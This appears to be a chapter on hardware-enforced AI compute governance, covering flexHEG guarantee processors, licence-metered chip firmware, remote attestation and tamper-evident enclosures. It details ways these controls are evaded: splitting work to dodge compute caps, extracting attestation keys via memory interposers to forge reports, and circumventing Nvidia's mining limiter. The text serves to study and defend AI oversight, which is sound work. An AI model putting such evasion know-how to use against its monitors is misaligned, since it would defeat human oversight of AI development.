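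For preventing accidents, then, an interlock's independence from the controlling software matters more than whether it is a circuit or a program. This is partly true of attacks as well, but putting the interlock on a second processor is not enough if an attacker who controls the first can reach it. A fixed circuit is almost automatically protected because nobody can reprogram it, while the designers of a software interlock have to close every route an attacker could use to change its program.

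The delivery robot's maker could do this with a second, very small computer that has its own wheel sensor and power supply and controls the drive's safe torque off function. It would run a few hundred lines of code, receive no data from the main processor, and be reprogrammable only through a connector inside the casing. An AI model or remote intruder controlling the main processor would have no more access to this limiter than to the fixed resistor. But an owner who opened the casing could plug into the connector and raise the limit to 12 mph, perhaps faster than he could solder in a new resistor.

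## Building rules into AI chips

The delivery robot's limiter works because it can cut the power to a motor. With an AI chip, the action people want to limit is the computation itself, such as training a very large model. Cutting the chip's power would stop every permitted computation along with the forbidden ones. For premise 4 (the machine can act only through the rule) to hold, some component has to observe what the chip is doing and be able to block it.

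The most detailed proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for states that distrust each other but want proof that neither is training dangerous models. The design adds a small, auditable "guarantee processor" that checks whether the AI chip is being used according to agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. The plans would be open source so that each side could look for hidden backdoors.

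### What the guarantee processor sees

The guarantee processor could use several kinds of measurement, including the contents of the AI chip's memory. This memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results, which show what kind of model the chip is working on. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a guarantee processor plugged into a spare slot in the server would read the memory through several other components, and a skilled attacker might make one of them return false contents.

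Network traffic matters because large models train on thousands of chips at once. Each chip on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the data passing between chips reveals that they are all working on one model. Power consumption is less detailed evidence, but it is hard to falsify without altering the hardware. To hide a forbidden computation, an attacker has to keep all these measurements consistent with each other.

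The guarantee processor is much too slow to repeat all the AI chip's work, but it can recheck a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as fast as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If each operation has a 1 in 192 chance of being rechecked, the processor has about a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 false results, and a 99.5 per cent chance with 1,000. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip carries out ten large operations a second, so a chip that misreported all of them would almost certainly be caught within two minutes. These estimates assume that the attacker cannot predict the sample and that the guarantee processor reads the true inputs.

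Measurement alone can't block a computation. In what Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. When the processor blocks this traffic, the effect resembles safe torque off in a motor drive, because the AI chip can keep calculating but its results never reach another chip or a person. The design doesn't require trust in the chip's internal circuits, which helps because manufacturers keep them secret.

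The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. This takes more computation the closer the interlock sits to the AI chip, because more data passes there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, which gives the following overheads.

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of computing power |
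|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Between neighbouring AI chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| Between the chip and the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could lower these figures. Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card, which is the cheapest position. Other companies can already replace this part. But neighbouring AI chips often have direct links that bypass the network card. An interlock there would restrict a group of chips as a whole but not the data they exchange with each other, so the enclosure would have to surround the entire group.

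### Four places for a rule

Petrie and Aarne identify four places to put a rule, from hardware built into the chip to ordinary software. These places differ in what they can enforce, as well as in protection and delay. The software option runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's main processor, and records what the AI chips do.

| Place | Protection | Delay | What it can do |
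|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Strongest, since signals need not leave the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Observe and block nearly any use |
| Retrofitted hardware | Depends on the enclosure, since the part is easier to detach | Perhaps 2 to 4 years | Observe and block data passing through the added part |
| Firmware | Signature checks, which physical attacks may defeat | Perhaps within a year for a simple rule | Stop a chip that lacks permission to run |
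| Software | Weakest against someone with physical access | Shortest | Prove what ran, but not stop the owner running something else |

The estimate for integrated hardware is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the changes to all leading chip designs. After the new chips go on sale, the old ones would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a range they take from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

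The second period depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, if nobody discarded any chips, those in use on a given day would provide about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. The old chips would still work but would be a small part of what the largest developers use. Slower growth would make the wait longer.

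### Proving past use and preventing future use

Software can produce a signed record of a training run, but the chip's owner can avoid creating one by running a different program. Such a record provides verification, which is evidence of what a chip has done, but not enforcement, which would stop the chip from doing something forbidden.

Verification can still deter people who cannot risk being caught, and it can also support a claim that something did not happen. Petrie and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which a company shows signed receipts for all the work its chips have done. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, each sustaining an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they can perform about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the receipts cover 95 per cent of that capacity, the company can hide at most about 5 × 10²³ operations a month, and a secret training run of 10²⁶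 operations would take about 16 years.

Stopping an overt adversary requires enforcement, because such an adversary would not mind leaving a gap in the receipts. The device itself has to block prohibited work, and its enclosure has to disable it before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. Verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of having been opened. Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise called a binding commitment. The owner voluntarily puts the chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot cancel it early, and can prove to others that the rule is in force.

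### Firmware that needs a licence

A chip's owner controls its connections and could block a stop signal sent from a distance. Petrie and colleagues therefore argue that the only reliable off switch is a permission to run that expires unless renewed, because the owner gains nothing by blocking a renewal.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that might need only a firmware update. A regulator signs a small licence file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.

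1. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, then records the number.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally.
4. It reduces the meter as the chip runs, and halts the chip at zero until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The owner could receive the licence file by email and carry it to a chip with no internet connection.

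Keeping a record of used licences is one of the harder parts. If the firmware stored the record in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier copy and reuse a licence. Fuses would prevent this, but Petrie expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could include a new random number in each request for permission, so that an old reply would not match.

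Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes renewing a licence only after the chip has sent signed evidence that it used the previous one. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

Disturbing the power supply might make the chip accept unsigned firmware, as happened on the Xbox One. An attacker could then install firmware without a meter. Petrie considers this kind of attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, unlike an attack that exploits a flaw in the signed firmware.

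Based on Nvidia's documentation, Petrie thinks the H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, though the documentation does not specify how much protected memory is free. Petrie estimates that a first working version would take three months and a more robust one six, but acknowledges that the chip's internal details are not public. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand as an existing example of licensing a chip's functions. Its customers buy licences to unlock some functions of their processors.

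Petrie's licence controls how long a chip runs, but not what it computes. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining it with verification, so that a regulator renews a licence only after seeing evidence that the chip was used as permitted. A company could then break the rules only until its current licences ran out. In one week, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.4 per cent of a run of 10²⁶.

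### Why a computation cap has to follow the model

A more direct rule would limit how much computation goes into any one model. The US government used such a threshold in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With the same 10,000 chips, reaching that number takes

*10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds*

or about 289 days. Each chip performs 10²² operations in that time, so it might seem enough to give every chip a meter that stops it at 10²².

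A developer could get around this cap without tampering with any meter. If 20,000 chips shared the work, they would finish in about 145 days, and each meter would reach only half its limit. The developer could also train the model on one set of chips for 200 days, save the weights, and resume on a second set whose meters started at zero. The cap would also stop a chip that had spent 289 days answering customers' questions and had never been used for training.

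Petrie and Aarne therefore attach the count to the data. Each interlock keeps a log of how many operations every chip has contributed to the data it holds, and sends the log with any data it passes to another chip. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips in both logs, keeps the higher number.

The log has to list each chip's operations separately because chips often send data back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes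 that AI chips routinely exchange.

When a new job starts, the operator switches each chip off and on, which erases its memory and resets its count. A developer who did this mid-run would have to reload the half-trained model from outside, so the scheme has to stop people from passing off a model as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to have inspected incoming data, or else delay loading it. The interlock can check either condition by comparing the data's hash with a signed statement from the auditor or with a dated public record.

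Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations, the wait is three months, and a developer wants to reach 10²⁷ by training in ten stages. On 100,000 chips, the computation takes about nine and a half months. The nine waits between stages add 27 months, so the whole run takes about three years. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter without delay, provided the interlock tracked the total.

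The count would still miss some work. If other chips generate a thousand solutions to a problem and pass on only the best one, the log may omit the work spent on the other 999. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a developer could train several smaller models, each below the cap, and build a system that sends each question to the most suitable one. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single model trained with the same total computation, which would limit the benefit of cheating, but they offer this as an untested intuition.

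A developer could also train a model up to the cap and then continue training it on chips without an interlock. To prevent this, the interlock could encrypt large models before they leave the chip, so that only other chips with guarantee processors could run them.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The rules described so far mostly count things, but Nvidia has already sold chips with a rule that had to recognise a particular kind of computation. Cryptocurrency miners earn money by calculating enormous numbers of hashes, which graphics cards do well. In 2021 many gamers could not get these cards. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that Nvidia's software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

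Nvidia said that more than software protected the limit. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, a company spokesman described a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the card's firmware. AnandTech was sceptical from the start in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, because miners would need to alter only one driver to use on every card.

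About a month after the announcement, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the company gave developers a test driver that lacked the complete limiting code. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* reports that one card then calculated more than 41 million hashes a second, up from 21.7 million. In a machine with several cards, only the first ran at full speed. The handshake did not prevent this because the driver came from Nvidia. HotHardware noted that miners could still download copies from other websites.

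Miners also attacked the limit directly. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that one mining program first raised the speed of limited cards to 70 per cent of normal. The limit did not prevent miners from mining a second currency alongside Ethereum, so they could still use a card's full capacity. After about a year, another program restored full speed for Ethereum alone on the more powerful RTX 3080 Ti, though some owners of other cards reported no improvement.

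Nvidia removed the limit in an October 2022 driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second when mining a currency closely related to Ethereum. By then, mining was no longer profitable even at full speed.

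The limit did slow many miners for months, which may have influenced who bought the cards. But Ethereum mining is a fixed procedure that every miner has to follow exactly, so it should be much easier to recognise than AI training, which developers constantly change. Petrie expects licensing firmware to be simpler to build than Nvidia's limit because the firmware does not have to tell one computation from another.

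For rules that do depend on the type of computation, Petrie and Aarne consider software that classifies the work automatically. An overt adversary could keep adjusting a forbidden computation until the classifier accepted it. A covert adversary would also risk inspectors later running a better classifier on the old records.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the developer declare each operation and the guarantee processor recheck a sample. This replaces guesswork with a record, which they estimate would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. No single guarantee processor could store all of that for long, so the processors would have to summarise it together as it came in.

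### Objections and prototypes

Owners of chips already in use have little reason to install firmware that restricts them, so Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that some people will always have unrestricted chips and that flexHEG could govern only the largest projects. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 unrestricted chips would need nearly eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 29 days for one of 10²⁴.

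Whether that is good enough depends on where the danger lies, which the people who write the rules have to guess. A fixed cap on computation also becomes looser as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given ability, a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows models that would once have needed 2 × 10²⁶. Chips also cannot distinguish some harmful uses from harmless ones. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a program for security flaws, which involves the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

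This is one reason they moved away from Davidad's original idea for flexHEG, in which chips would enforce all the rules by themselves without reporting to anyone. They now expect that owners will have to share at least some information with an authority, and that early versions will need occasional physical inspections.

Chip owners would also object to the cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1 to 2 per cent increase would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require the scheme, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly support it. Encrypting all traffic between a chip and its memory takes 11 per cent of computing power, so it would be acceptable only with strong support from leaders. False alarms could also disrupt training. If each of 10,000 chips wrongly halted once in ten years, there would be nearly three halts a day, and each might interrupt a training run that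 used all the chips.

Only parts of the design had reached the prototype stage when Petrie and Aarne described it in April 2025. One prototype measured an AI chip's power use in detail from outside the chip, which can help verify what the chip is doing but cannot block it. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing software that produces signed records of how a model was trained. Nvidia had released an early version of the protected computing mode that such records can rely on, but it worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

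Petrie and Aarne divided the remaining research into four projects: an enclosure that shows tampering, a guarantee processor, a reliable record of operations, and programs that check the record against the rules. Their estimates for these projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results into a working system. They put the budget for a major effort at $10 million to $100 million. Their target for large-scale deployment was 2027, because they expected companies to build many of the data centres for advanced AI between 2025 and 2030.

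## Proving remotely what a machine is running

According to premise 5, someone holding the machine cannot alter the rule or extract the machine's secrets, at least not without being noticed. The secrets matter most when the person relying on the rule is far away, such as a regulator who cannot see what an AI chip is computing in a data centre abroad. The regulator cannot rely on the machine's own report of which program it is running, because a tampered machine can send the same report as an intact one.

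Attestation is meant to let a device prove remotely what it is running. The device signs a statement identifying its hardware and code. Several proposals for AI chips depend on attestation, including signed receipts for the work a chip has done and licences that a regulator renews only after seeing evidence of how the owner used the previous licence.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

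Suppose the county wants proof that a robot is running version 2 of its firmware, which has the 8 mph limit. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a procedure for servers that would work roughly as follows for the robot.

1. The chipmaker builds a secret into the processor, which derives a private attestation key from it. The maker also issues a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
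2. When the robot starts, a protected part of the processor hashes the code as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The county sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the version of its own security firmware. The random number stops the robot's owner from sending an old report again.
4. The county checks the signature, uses the maker's certificates to confirm that the key is genuine, and compares the measurement with the hash of version 2.

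Remote attestation depends on the attestation key staying secret, because a report signed with a stolen key passes every check. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of the technologies involved, notes that even a genuine report proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

A valid report also doesn't prove which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on relay attacks, in which a customer checks a legitimate server but ends up sending encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks.

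### Protection from the machine's own operating system

An operating system can normally read and change the memory of every program it runs. An owner who controls the operating system could therefore copy a key from memory, or alter a program after the processor had measured it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by setting aside a protected area of the processor. The processor blocks even the operating system from accessing this area, and encrypts the area's data before sending it to the memory modules, which are separate parts on the motherboard.

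Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to AI chips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) lets one party run the chip, another secure it, and a third control the data. For example, a hospital could rent a server from Microsoft and rely on Intel to keep Microsoft from reading patient records.

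### Encryption that repeats itself

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these protections. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, in the path of the encrypted data.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory |
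| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia Confidential Computing, with current DDR5 memory |

Sakurai traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a common weakness, and WireTap exploited it too. The processor's encryption is deterministic, which means that its output depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

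*ciphertext = E(key, address, data)*

The same data at the same address therefore always encrypts to the same ciphertext. If an address holds either "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt anything will still see only two ciphertexts there and, after learning which is which, can read every later answer.

WireTap and TEE.fail used such repetition to find attestation keys. The keys produce the same general type of signature that Sony once misused on the PlayStation 3:

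*s × k = z + r × d*

Here *d* is the private key, *k* is a random number chosen for this signature, and anyone can see or calculate the other three values. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. To compute a signature, the processor works through *k* a few bits at a time and looks up a stored value for each group of bits. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recognised the encrypted values as the processor read them. If each group has four bits, there are only 16 values to tell apart, and 64 readings reveal a 256-bit *k*. That leaves *d* as the only unknown in the equation, so a single signature was enough to work out an Intel attestation key.

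Battering RAM took a more active approach. According to Intel, the device made different memory addresses lead to the same location, which let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory. Jesse De Meulemeester, the first author, said in KU Leuven's announcement that the device "overpowers Intel's and AMD's multi-million investments". The university also says the attack leaves no trace.

An earlier estimate put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment with second-hand electronics, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The cost of the equipment doesn't include their expertise, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that they published the schematics, so the next attacker doesn't have to design the equipment.

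### One opened machine can vouch for others

Chuang and colleagues took a key from a machine that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report on a computer with no protection. The report could show an approved program running inside a TEE while the computer was running a different program without protection.

The Nvidia chip's attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to confirm which AI chip the server is using. The attackers could forge that confirmation, so they could present a genuine report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own, without compromising the chip itself. A distant regulator would have received valid signatures from both Intel's and Nvidia's hardware while the AI model ran without any protection.

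An extracted key is a file that anyone can copy, so once an attacker has opened one machine by hand, the attack spreads as easily as a software attack.

The damage is greatest when many machines share a secret. In the Secret blockchain network, every validator (a computer that checks transactions) kept the same master key inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking one validator, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. If a network had 100 operators, each with a 1 per cent chance of opening its own machine, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63 per cent.

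A regulator can make copied keys less useful by keeping a register of chips. Sakurai points out that the maker's certificate ties an attestation key to the identity number of one processor, so a thousand computers using one stolen key would all appear to be the same computer. To falsify the reports of 10,000 registered machines, the owner would have to extract 10,000 keys, which would take about five person-years at an assumed hour per machine. A state could easily do this, but a company might struggle to keep so much work secret. The register doesn't prevent one opened machine from sending false reports about its own work, and it doesn't help with chips that the regulator never knew about.

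A leaked attestation key weakens some rules but not others. If somebody published the delivery robot's key, its fixed resistor would still limit its speed, but the county could no longer trust the robot's reports. A rule that an AI chip may exchange data only with approved chips is more vulnerable, because an unrestricted chip could use a stolen key to pass as an approved one.

### The makers' reply

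Intel and AMD did not promise to fix their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on the two earlier attacks, citing a paper it published in 2021, and did not change it in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies repeated the argument after another attack in September 2026, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

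Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The disagreement comes partly from a cloud company's two roles. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design distrusts the company as operator of the server's software but trusts it as keeper of the hardware. This distinction is reasonable for a hospital renting a server, because an intruder might well take over a large data centre's software without getting past its guards, and a TEE is useful against that intruder.

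The distinction fails when the owner is the adversary, because the owner of an AI server controls both its software and its hardware. The makers concede this in their reply, since they never claimed that the product would work against such an owner. Some customers have ignored the warning. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain services that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. They showed that a dishonest operator in one of these services, BuilderNet, could read secret settings and profit from other people's transactions without detection.

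When the researchers announced TEE.fail, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. This gives a regulator little reassurance, because an owner who successfully forged reports would leave little evidence.

### False reports with genuine signatures

Keeping the attestation key secret is necessary but not sufficient, as attacks published in 2026 show. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly. The encryption shows that the data were once valid, but not that they are fresh, meaning current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a notebook without dates, whose reader has no reason to suspect that someone prevented a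 new line from being written.

On a server with Intel TDX, researchers started a virtual machine running a program of their choice. They used discarded writes to gain access to the machine's protected records and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. When they requested a report, Intel's firmware signed the false measurement with the genuine key, so they didn't need to extract the key. They could also read another customer's protected memory in TDX's default mode. SC Media reported that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

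The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on DDR5 could only read memory traffic, and only by slowing the memory down. DDRop's device works at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. The rest of the attack happens in software, so the attacker needs physical access only once. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install the device, or that someone could plant it while the server is in transit.

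In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that required no physical access and let whoever controlled an AMD server's software forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that the motherboard's firmware had to lock the settings that route data inside the processor. AMD's design treats that firmware as untrusted but did not force it to lock them. Malicious firmware could leave the settings unlocked, like the register in premise 3, and divert the data that should have set up the memory protection. The processor still reported that the protection was working.

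AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same routing system, which also produced valid reports for programs of the attacker's choice. StackWarp, an attack published in January by the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, interfered with protected virtual machines while they were running, so a measurement taken when the code loads cannot reveal the change. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had already released updates for most of the affected processors.

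These software attacks are more alarming in one way, because a remote intruder might carry them out, but they are easier to repair. A report includes the version of the processor's security firmware, so a regulator can reject any machine that lacks the latest update. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that undermines this check on Milan, one generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracts the seed from which each processor derives its attestation keys. An update normally gives the processor a new key, but anyone with the seed can derive that key too and sign a false report that the machine is up to date.

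### Revoking keys

If a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and anyone who checks the manufacturer's revocation list will reject reports signed with that key. Revocation works well when somebody publishes the key on the internet, but someone using a key covertly will keep it private, and reports signed with it will look the same as before.

Revocation can be slow even after someone discovers a compromised machine. Sakurai notes that somebody first has to report it to the chipmaker, which may take time to act. A regulator with its own revocation list could act sooner. But revoking one key does not fix the weakness that exposed it, and the owner can extract another key from the next machine. A regulator could instead reject every processor with the weakness, but Chuang and colleagues say TEE.fail affects nearly all server TEEs on the market, so this would leave honest owners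 with hardly any hardware to use.

### Better memory encryption

The repetition would disappear if the processor mixed a counter into the encryption and increased it at every write:

*ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)*

Writing "yes" twice would then produce two different ciphertexts, so the eavesdropper could no longer match them. A short authentication code stored with each block of data would reveal changes (integrity protection), and checking the counter would reveal old data, including data left behind by DDRop.

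The processor has to store the counters where an attacker cannot reset them to earlier values. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, 512 MB of memory needs 64 MB of counters, and 1 TB needs 128 GB, which is far too much to keep inside the processor. The counters therefore have to go in ordinary memory, protected by further layers of counters, the last of which is small enough to stay on the chip. Each extra layer can slow down a read.

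Intel's original SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave it up on servers to raise the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has told them that it cannot update the encryption in existing processors, so Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Programmers can add changing numbers to sensitive data before the processor encrypts it, but The Hacker News warns that such software measures are likely to be expensive.

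Intel offers a mode with cryptographic integrity checks on some recent processors, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. Integrity checks cannot detect a device that only reads memory traffic. They also did not stop DDRop, because this mode does not check that memory returns the most recently written data. With the mode switched on, De Meulemeester and colleagues could no longer read another customer's memory, but they could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

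### Guarded premises

An interposer is harmless if nobody can get near the machine to install it. Since the attacks, some blockchain services have begun checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. Sakurai proposes a general method in which the organisation guarding a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's identity number, and a customer accepts an attestation report only if it carries the same number. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The earlier *Proof of Cloud* (2025) relied instead on a trusted platform module, which Sakurai criticises as slower and as another component to attack.

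Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies. All of these schemes work only if the organisation that signs the certificate is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If an AI company certified the servers it was suspected of misusing, the certificate would be no better evidence than the company's word.

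The scheme makes more sense if a third party runs the building, such as an inspectorate set up jointly by two rival states. That party would also have to check that registered processors were still inside, because a removed processor's certificate stays valid until the guard notices and revokes it. Few owners of AI chips would hand over their data centres this way. The others would need to protect each machine with an enclosure that detects when somebody opens it.

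## Enclosures that resist, reveal or respond to opening

An owner has to open the server to fit an interposer like the one in the TEE.fail attack. An enclosure can therefore support premise 5, that someone holding the machine cannot alter the rule or extract its secrets, or at least cannot do so unnoticed. But makers use "tamper-proof" for enclosures that do quite different jobs, as the delivery robot's fixed resistor shows.

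The maker could cast the circuit board in hard epoxy, so that replacing the resistor takes the owner a day instead of an hour. Engineers call this tamper resistance. A numbered seal across the casing provides tamper evidence, because an inspector can later see that somebody has opened it. For tamper response, the maker could add a circuit that detects the opening and permanently disables the motor drive. The value of each measure depends on whether the adversary is covert, and fears being caught, or overt, and does not.

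| Protection | Against a covert adversary | Against an overt adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Adds time and cost, and makes a clean repair harder | Adds time and cost |
| Tamper evidence | Deters, provided somebody inspects | Achieves almost nothing |
| Tamper response | Destroys the secret or the device, which is hard to explain away | Destroys what the adversary wanted, if it acts fast enough |

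Someone who plans to race a used robot on private land can cut off the seal. The response circuit would stop him, but it is the most complicated protection and the only one that can accidentally ruin a robot.

### Seals and cameras

Petrie and Aarne suggest monitoring AI chips with seals and round-the-clock video, both of which are used to monitor nuclear materials. Data centres usually have the cameras already, and a sealed box probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

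Suppose an intruder has a 95 per cent chance of opening and resealing a box without leaving a visible trace. If he opens 100 boxes and an inspector examines them all, the chance that he escapes detection is

*0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006*

or less than 1 per cent. Like random inspections, a mediocre seal may therefore be good enough when cheating takes many chips, but not when a single box holds a valuable secret.

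The calculation assumes that each attempt carries a separate risk. But somebody who discovers how to remove and replace the seal perfectly can use the same method on every box. Anyone who relies on seals should therefore have skilled people try to defeat them, and should combine different kinds of protection, since a trick that works on a seal is unlikely to work on a camera. The inspector also needs a record of each seal's unique markings, or the intruder could fit a new one.

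### A wall that detects a hole

A responsive enclosure usually has a conductive mesh in its walls, typically one long, thin track folded back and forth so closely that a drill can hardly miss it. A circuit inside continually measures the track's resistance or capacitance. Cutting the track changes the reading at once, so a careful attacker would try to bypass a section with a wire before cutting it.

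The circuit has to detect that wire without reacting to ordinary changes. If the track is 20 metres long, bypassing 10 centimetres of it lowers the resistance by 0.5 per cent. But the resistance of copper rises by about 0.39 per cent per degree, so a server that warms by 30 degrees under load would change the reading by about 12 per cent. A circuit set to tolerate changes of that size would also miss a wire that bypassed two metres of track. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing two tracks that run side by side, because heat affects both about equally and a hole usually does not.

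Some attacks leave the enclosure wall intact. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, lasers, power-supply disturbances, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Cold is a threat because chilled memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power, which gives an attacker time to read a key that should have disappeared. If several sensors can each trigger the response, an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single part. Another method sends radio signals through the inside of the enclosure and looks for changes in how they travel, although researchers had used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite.

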